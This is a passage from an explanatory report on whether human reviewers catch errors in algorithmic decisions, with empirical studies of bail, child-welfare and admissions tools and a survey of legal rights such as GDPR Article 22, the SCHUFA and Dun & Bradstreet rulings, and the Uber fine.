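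The obvious remedies don't seem to help much. Experts become complacent as easily as novices, and warning people about automation bias does not noticeably reduce it. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, because people put less effort into a task they share.

Zerilli and colleagues propose working around the problem, mainly by keeping software out of high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled person. An agency can also split a decision so that software handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people have real work to do on the rest. Zerilli and colleagues also allow some plainly unreliable tools that give people information they could not get for themselves, since a judge who knows that a score is often wrong is less likely to defer to it. They urge great caution about this option.

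Their example of splitting a decision well between software and staff is a system that New Zealand's accident insurance scheme planned to introduce in 2018. The scheme received about 2 million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. The software could accept simple claims but could not decline any, so nobody had to watch it for wrongful refusals. It passed doubtful or complicated claims to staff. If it wrongly accepted a claim, the scheme bore the cost, not an injured person. Staff might still come to see every claim the software passed to them as suspect, so the arrangement reduces the problem but does not remove it.

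A weakness of the main rule is that software can be much better than people and still make many mistakes. If officials misjudge 20% of claims and software misjudges 8%, using the software helps claimants on average. But if the argument about complacency is right, supervisors will miss most of the software's errors. The claimants affected therefore need another protection, such as an appeal to someone who starts from the evidence rather than the score.

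### Oversight as a defence of faulty tools

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can do this, although most of the evidence suggests they can't. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have rejected. When the tool makes a mistake, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the output rather than on the people who built the tool or chose to use it.

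He would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its staff can supervise the algorithm as proposed. The public could then review the agency's case.

Some evidence suggests that adding a human reassures people whether or not it protects them. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that searched for illegal holiday rentals using either software alone or software and a human official. They rated the combination as more able and more benevolent, and those who rated ability higher also tended to find the process fairer. The researchers did not test whether the official would catch errors, and participants had no way of knowing. Two earlier studies found no such preference, so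 the effect may depend on how researchers describe the official's role.

Green argues convincingly against untested human oversight. His argument gives weaker support for agencies removing the human reviewer, which could leave claimants with the same faulty tool and nobody to correct its errors. His own proposal allows human oversight where evidence supports it, and there is some such evidence.

### Caseworkers who corrected the score

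The best-known examples come from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies of such work. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, and that they overrode it even when this required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

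The second result is weaker evidence of good oversight than the first, because a smaller gap does not show that the workers chose the right children. Both studies are also several years old and provide little evidence about newer software. Still, these workers could do better than the people in the online experiment because they spoke to the callers, so they knew things that the score did not reflect, and because they regarded the final decision as theirs.

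Schechtman and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence among advisers at Georgia State University who used an algorithm to find students in need of help. They estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have.

### Judges with and without a score

Unlike such studies, a randomised trial can show what the same people would have decided without the software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial from Dane County, Wisconsin, that Imai and colleagues first reported in 2023. It covered 1,891 first hearings after an arrest. In each case a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool mentioned earlier, produced a recommendation for every case, but judges saw it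 only in a randomly chosen subset of cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool recommended bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and tool both chose bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases without seeing its advice and in 24.5% after seeing it. The advice therefore had some influence, though the overall share of people given cash bail stayed at about a quarter.

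As in the bail simulations, nobody knows how people given bail would have behaved without it, but random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose that 750 of every 1,000 defendants would have caused no trouble on a signature bond (these numbers are invented). If the judge gives 600 of those 750 a signature bond without the tool and 620 with it, the tool has spared 20 people unnecessary bail. The difference would still be 20 if the true number were 700 or 800, because random assignment makes that number about the same with and without the tool.

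Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the tool's advice did not significantly change needless bail, missed risks or the total of the two. It also did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, so the judge improved on the tool, which supports premise 5. The researchers used interim data and presented the findings as an illustration of their method, so the full trial could give different results.

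Observational studies had found more favourable results. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 such studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that the use of risk tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

More recent work suggests that the results depend on the judge. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some beat the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to make good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict how a person will behave.

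Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time. This doesn't refute the complacency argument, because pretrial tools are not very reliable. In one review they had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, so judges see them fail often and might scrutinize a much better tool less.

### Admissions officers and two versions of a score

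Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models from slightly different years of past admissions data. Both predicted admission about equally well, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one score for each applicant, from a randomly chosen model. If the officers followed the score, admission would depend partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

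Where the models disagreed, applicants whose officers saw the higher score were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The officers did not seem to be deferring to the scores.

Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. It rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. And because there is no correct answer about whom to admit, the experiment cannot show that the officers corrected any mistakes. They may have weighed the score and sensibly discounted small differences, or mostly ignored it. The university had also told them to treat the score as a rough guide, and it never used the score as a cut-off.

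Recommendations can have much more influence elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues (2025), whom Lee and colleagues cite as a contrast, found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions.

### After months of use

Most trials are poorly suited to detecting complacency because they treat a supervisor's first case with a tool the same as her five-hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

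They separate four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose doctors who have never used a diagnostic tool get 80% of cases right.

| Situation | Cases right | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the tool | 88% | Immediate effect: +8 points |
| After six months with the tool | 83% | Habituation effect: –5 points, compared with first use |
| The same 83%, compared with never using the tool | 83% | Global effect: +3 points |
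| After six months, with the tool taken away | 74% | Skilling effect: –6 points, compared with never using it |

A one-week trial of this tool would show a benefit of about eight points, although the lasting benefit is three. It would also not show that the doctors had become worse at working without the tool, which matters if they are supposed to notice when it is wrong.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to always have the tool, never have it, gain it partway through or lose it partway through. They show that the common alternative, giving the same person the tool in some cases but not others, produces biased results if using it changes how that person handles the other cases. The Dane County trial used this common design. Imai and colleagues looked for such carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak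 to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi's paper offers a method and simulations, so it doesn't show how these tools change supervisors in courts or benefits offices.

### What an override rate hides

Reviewers can override some of a system's recommendations and still miss most of its errors, so the number of overrides doesn't prove that staff are in control, although agencies sometimes cite it as proof. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer who has a minute for each case overrides 2% of its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and she overrides 20. Even if all 20 overrides are right, 80 of the 100 errors remain.

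If only half of her overrides are right, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 10 new ones, so claimants as a group are no better off than if she had approved everything. A higher override rate is not necessarily better, as the table shows.

| Overrides per 1,000 outputs | Errors corrected | New errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all right | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 20, half right | 10 | 10 | 100 |
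| 100, all right | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, chosen at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |

A reviewer who overrides one output in ten could be correcting all of the software's errors or nearly doubling them. A low override rate may be appropriate if the software is rarely wrong. To tell these cases apart, an agency needs to know what share of wrong outputs and what share of correct outputs its reviewers change.

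### When oversight helps, and how to test it

Oversight has worked best where supervisors had relevant information that the software lacked, as the call screeners and the better judges did, and were free to act on it. It also seems to help if supervisors are good at the task without assistance. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wang and Baiocchi, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for premise 5, because the argument for deploying software applies mainly where it outperforms people.

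These are tendencies, so an agency still has to find out whether its own staff catch errors. Walter concludes that human monitors should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. One way to get such proof is to plant errors and see whether staff catch them. Zerilli and colleagues recommend a similar practice, called catch trials, to keep supervisors alert, but note that it needs more research.

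A benefits office could test whether its reviewers catch errors by using closed claims for which a full investigation has established the correct outcome. It would attach a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, then mix them into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers would know that the office runs such tests but not which claims are tests. The office would make sure that no decision on a test claim took effect.

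Suppose an office tests its reviewers by planting 200 errors in the software's recommendations, and they catch 60, or 30%. The margin of error is about six percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, it would be about 20 points, too wide to be of much use. Suppose the reviewers also wrongly reject 1% of the correct recommendations, and the software is wrong in 10% of real cases. At these rates, for every 1,000 recommendations, the reviewers correct 30 of the 100 errors and introduce 9 new ones, leaving 79. The office can then decide whether that is good enough or whether the reviewers need more time, more information or a different task.

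The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Reviewers who catch misplaced decimal points may still miss an excuse that isn't in the file, so some test claims should include a claimant, perhaps played by a staff member, who will explain what happened if the reviewer calls. The errors should also be rare, because reviewers who come across one every few minutes will be more watchful than usual. Repeating the test after six months would show whether the reviewers had become complacent. The office should also check what happened to the staff who overrode recommendations most often, since a reviewer who catches an error in a test may let a similar one pass in a real case if her manager complains about the delay.

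Planting errors can't show whether human overseers catch mistakes in judgements on which informed people disagree, such as the one at Ray Soileau's parole hearing, because no investigation can establish which answer is correct.

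## Legal rights against decisions made without a person

An agency can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers fail, but this doesn't help a claimant whose case they have already got wrong. She needs a way to object herself. Several legislatures have given people subject to automated decisions a right to information, a human reviewer, or both. Where these rights apply, they contradict premise 4 of the argument for deployment, that nobody owes people reasons the system cannot give.

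A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automatically generated profile, and an EU directive of 1995 extended a similar protection to other decisions. The most important such protection today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union described this right as a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke individually. A bank that refuses loans solely by automated means, without a lawful exception, therefore breaks the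 law even if no applicant complains.

The word "solely" is the main limit on Article 22, which does not apply if a person takes the decision. A company may therefore be tempted to involve someone only as a formality. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, that is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic.

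The effect on the person must also be serious, which means either a legal effect, such as losing a benefit, or a similarly significant one. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that may be similarly significant: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Software that chooses which advertisement someone sees will usually fall outside the rule, although it may use much of the same data.

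The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines, so a bank cannot rely on the contract exception merely because software is cheaper than staff. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might have a better case. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant's consent is hardly free if refusing means not being considered for the job.

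Even under an exception, the person still has some protection. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

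Calvin Alexander's risk score barred him from a parole hearing in Louisiana. European criminal justice agencies come under a separate directive with a similar rule on automated decisions. Under that rule, a legislature could have authorised a cut-off score like Louisiana's, but it would also have had to give Alexander a right to human intervention. Louisiana's law removed the parole board's power to intervene, so it would probably break the rule even though a legislature had approved it.

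### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells assessments of people's creditworthiness. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as others in the group have. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

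If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to OQ, because it had made no decision. The bank could not have explained it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU regarded this as a gap in legal protection that would let companies get round Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

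This partly solves the problem of the bank employee who officially decides on a loan but does little more than approve the computer's recommendation. Whether his involvement is meaningful matters less if the score already counts as a decision in law. Scoring companies then need their own exception. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated how lenders use scores but not how scores are produced.

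The ruling does not settle how heavily a lender has to rely on the score. Suppose a strict bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while a more flexible bank refuses 60 after its staff have looked at payslips and savings. The strict bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is much less clear that the flexible one does, even though both bought the same score from the same company. Whether a company can lawfully produce a score therefore depends partly on how its customers use it, which the company may not know and can control only through its contracts.

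### What explanation people are owed

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Its preamble mentions one, but a preamble is not binding by itself, and Article 22 does not use the word. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2017 that this gave people a right to general information about how a system works, but not to the reasons for a particular decision.

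The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) upheld a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The explanation she received was misleading. It said that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting", and it included a score that showed her credit standing as very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should get, at a minimum, her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what it told her.

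The judges ruled that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a legal round-up, summarises the ruling as a duty to help people understand which of their data the organisation used, and how.

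The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. As the earlier loan example showed, such an explanation can leave a mistake in the file hidden. But Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their data, and the applicant could probably find the mistake if she asked for both the explanation and the copy.

A company can still object that a full answer would reveal a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the CJEU requires the company to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which examines it in private, weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

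Complexity is an even weaker excuse than secrecy. Under the regulators' guidelines, on which the court drew, it does not justify failing to inform people. If a bank's neural network gives no usable account of its refusals, it may be unlawful for the bank to let the network refuse anyone. But a plausible post hoc explanation could satisfy an applicant without being true. CK's case shows why somebody has to be able to check. An invented rationale would breach her right to know the principles *actually* applied, but she could not detect it from the letter alone.

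### Later rulings and a proposal to rewrite the rule

National authorities have since applied the two judgments in several cases, listed in PPC Land's trade press report *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025. Two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

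In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital laws. It would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. This part was still a proposal in August 2026. The court already treats the right as a prohibition with exceptions, so the change of form may matter less than the change to the contract exception, which organisations could rely on even if a person could have made the decision instead.

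Under the present text, if a loan officer could assess the application, that is a good argument that automation isn't necessary. The proposal would remove that argument and open the exception to almost any lender, employer or platform that offers a contract. Supporters could reply that the existing test is unworkable because a person could make nearly any decision given enough time and money. That criticism is fair, but the proposal would also lift most of the limit that the word "necessary" imposes.

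### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to the Uber app. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch regulator, took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator had already imposed two fines arising from the complaint, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

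In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from the European Data Protection Board, reports that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were locked out. The regulator concluded that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

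Article 22 fits these facts closely. The CNIL explains that the deactivations counted as automated because no human took part in the decision, and that they were significant because a blocked driver cannot earn money from rides. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, describes the signs of fraud, which included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips a driver had accepted without meaning to complete them. A detour may have an innocent explanation. The driver may have been avoiding an accident, or the passenger may have asked to stop at a pharmacy. Software that has only the route data cannot distinguish these cases from fraud, and nobody asked drivers for an explanation before blocking them.

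Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The last claim contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly on the grounds that few people were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many drivers the practices affected in total.

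Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in question in 2021 and the deactivations for low ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). It says its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

The size of the fine depends on Uber's turnover as well as the harm to drivers. The legal maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion for Uber in 2025. The maximum for Uber was therefore around €1.78 billion, and the fine came to about 1.85% of turnover. Regulators tie fines to turnover so that a large company cannot treat them as a minor cost of doing business. Uber has appealed and may never pay the full amount. No court has given a final ruling, and according to an analysis that PPC Land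 cites, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far has been annulled or is under challenge.

### Weaker and different rights elsewhere

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK version, and most automated decisions no longer need one of the three exceptions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that a company can now rely on its legitimate interests, a much broader ground, if it puts safeguards in place. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and get a human review. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more restricted.

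On Mills & Reeve's reading, Uber's process would not automatically have been legal in the UK. A company could let software suspend a driver, but it would have to tell him so and let him appeal to a person. The main difference is that EU law usually requires a person to decide before the driver loses his income, while UK law allows a person to review the case afterwards, when he asks.

These safeguards apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. They cover a decision that an official merely signs, because a signature is not meaningful involvement. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that they do not cover a decision in which an official is genuinely involved, even if the software strongly influences the result. This leaves a gap when an official considers the case but gives great weight to a score she cannot examine. In the EU, the SCHUFA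 ruling might treat that score as a decision in itself. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it came after the UK left the EU.

Australia has chosen a weaker duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy law must describe in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses to make decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty is broader in one respect, because it also covers software that does something substantially and directly related to a decision that a person then makes. But it does not give people a right to an explanation of their own case or to a human reviewer. Under Robodebt, people might have learned from such a policy that the government compared their benefits with their tax records, but the policy would not have had to disclose the averaging, which was the mistake.

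Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is closer to the European model. It bars decisions with legal or substantial effects that rest solely on automated profiling of matters such as a person's creditworthiness, health or conduct. It makes exceptions for certain contracts and for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct with appropriate protections. In these cases, people must be able to make representations and receive enough information about the underlying logic to do so.

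| | Does the rule cover decisions that a person helps to make? | When may an organisation automate a significant decision? | What can the person get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if someone draws strongly on an automated score | Under a contract, a law or explicit consent | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| UK | Not if the person's involvement is meaningful | On most legal grounds, with safeguards | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
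| Australia | Yes, if the software's part is substantial and direct | The duty sets no limit | A general description in the privacy policy |
| South Africa | No | Under certain contracts, or a law or code | Information about the logic and a chance to make representations |

South Africa's most important court case on automated decisions, however, relied mainly on the constitutional right to social assistance. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began during the pandemic, pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. Applicants had to apply online, and software compared their details with government databases and checked their bank accounts. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month could lose the grant. Bank deposits are a poor proxy for income because they may be loans or a relative's contribution to a funeral.

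The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour, finding that the online-only process and the automated checks unlawfully excluded people who were entitled to the grant. The government sought leave to appeal, so the judgment may not be final. If it stands, it will help people who never knew why the software rejected them, because the court objected to the rules and not to individual results.

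### Courts and hidden tools

Much of the law on these rights depends on whether a person or a machine made the decision. When a judge or official clearly made the decision, but used a tool whose workings are hidden, courts have to decide whether it was still fair, and they have reached quite different conclusions.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom police had linked to a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool discussed earlier, which rated him high risk. He received six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that a tool based on group statistics denied him an individual sentence.

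The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the defendant could check the answers and public records from which COMPAS had produced the scores, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the scores. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also include written warnings, for instance that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies had found that COMPAS may rate minority defendants too high.

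Checking the answers is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form and still could not show that it mattered. The warnings that a score might be biased may not help much either. A judge who reads one does not learn how biased the score is or in which direction it is wrong for the defendant in front of her, and research on automation bias gives little reason to expect warnings to work.

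A Dutch court was far less accommodating in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. A flag led to an investigation, not directly to a penalty. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The UK's benefits department makes a similar argument today.

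In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but neither they nor anyone flagged by the system could verify how it worked, so the court could not be sure that the interference with privacy was justified or that the system did not discriminate. The judges did not need to decide whether a risk flag was an automated decision under Article 22. The government did not appeal.

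The two courts faced similar secrecy but ruled against different parties for lack of evidence. The Wisconsin defendant had to accept a tool he could not examine because he failed to show that it had harmed him, while the state in The Hague had to stop using its tool because it would not provide the evidence needed to justify it. The Dutch approach seems better for systems that a government chooses and controls, since only the government can supply the evidence. If the tool works well, fraud that it would have found may go undetected, but the state can avoid this by letting a court or an independent auditor examine the model in confidence, as Dun & Bradstreet must now do with its trade secrets.

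Huq proposes using an older principle to fill the gap left by the new data protection rules in the UK. In a dispute about grammar schools in Tameside in the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had ordered the local council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could make the selection without the teachers' help.

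Huq argues that an official who relies on AI has a similar duty to inquire. If the software materially influences her decision, she should look into its suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more she relies on it, the more she should find out. For example, before using a model to stop payments to a claimant with irregular earnings, a benefits official might need to ask whether anyone had tested it on such claimants. She presumably could not test the software herself, so her department would have to do it and give her the results.

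The main difficulty with this proposal is that the duty normally requires little. Courts leave it largely to the authority to decide what to investigate, and they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. It is not enough that further inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority may be acting irrationally if it relies heavily on a model without knowing anything about its reliability. This is plausible for an untested tool, but a department with one reassuring report from the vendor would be much harder to challenge.

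An English precedent gives the proposal some indirect support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the relevant details confidential. The ruling rested on a statutory duty to consider equality rather than on the Tameside principle, but it shows that judges may expect a public body to investigate a product before relying on it.

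### What the rights are worth to the people who hold them

Critics object that rights like these leave enforcement to the people least able to manage it. The court cases above support this. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and the case then had to return to a German court. In CK's case, which concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation. She was still trying to enforce that ruling in 2025. The French drivers waited about six years for the fine against Uber, and none of that money goes to them. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

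PPC Land describes a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. Most of the employers the UK regulator spoke to did not realise their decisions were solely automated, and such employers are unlikely to tell rejected job applicants about this kind of right.

A right to human review can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 600 of them know that they can ask for a human review, roughly the Dutch proportion. If one in five of those 600 asks, which is a guess, the office receives 120 requests. If the reviewers find 30% of the errors, as in the earlier example of a benefits office that tested its staff, only 36 of the 1,000 people get the right decision. Raising the reviewers' success rate to 90% would increase that total to only 108. Doubling the number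 who ask would also help, but an office that expected far fewer mistakes than requests might then be unable to give each case much time.

The 36 are also unlikely to be typical, because people are more likely to contest a refusal if they write confidently, have a lawyer in the family or can live without the money for a few months. A right that depends on a written request with documents attached would help Alexander, who cannot read or write, less than almost anyone else the software assessed.

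Still, replacing individual rights with supervision by regulators would lose important facts that only the people affected know. Only the woman who was refused a loan knows that a missed payment on her file isn't hers, and only the driver knows why he took a detour. No audit of the bank's or Uber's model would find this out. A regulator can discover that a system makes too many mistakes, but usually only the person concerned can show that her case is one of them.

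A few complaints can also change the rules for many people. About 170 drivers brought the case that led to the fine, and Uber ended its practices during the case, though the complaint may not have been the reason. After OQ's case, scoring companies across the EU had to look for a legal basis for scores on which lenders rely heavily. Both cases depended on people willing to wait for years. The drivers had an organisation to act for them. This may be the most practical answer to the objection about burden, since one organisation can collect complaints that would be too small or difficult for each person to pursue.

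Even an organisation needs someone to come forward, and some people have no reason to suspect a problem. If hiring software rejects deaf applicants twice as often as others, a deaf applicant cannot tell this from her own rejection, and a full explanation of her score might not reveal it either. Only someone with access to all the results can find the pattern.

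## Rules on the systems and decisions reserved for people

The developer of a hiring tool and the employers who use it can examine all its results. Legislators have begun to impose duties on such organisations that apply whether or not a rejected applicant complains. They have banned some uses of software, required tests and records for others, and reserved certain decisions for people. Several of the most important rules had not taken effect by December 2026.

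| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| EU: no inferring emotions at work or in education, no predicting crime from profiling alone | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU: duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU: duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| California: only a health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary | Since 1 January 2025 |
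| Illinois: limits on AI in therapy | Since August 2025 |
| California: no workplace surveillance tools that infer emotions | From 1 January 2027 |
| California: no dismissal or discipline by software alone | From 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado: notices, explanations and human review | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the company x.AI delays it |
| United States: reasons for refusing credit | Since the 1970s |
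| Canada: impact assessments for federal systems | Since April 2020 |

### Uses the EU forbids

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a short list of uses, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One banned use is inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not use software that judges from an agent's voice whether she is angry. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science, and the research on facial expressions described earlier supports those doubts.

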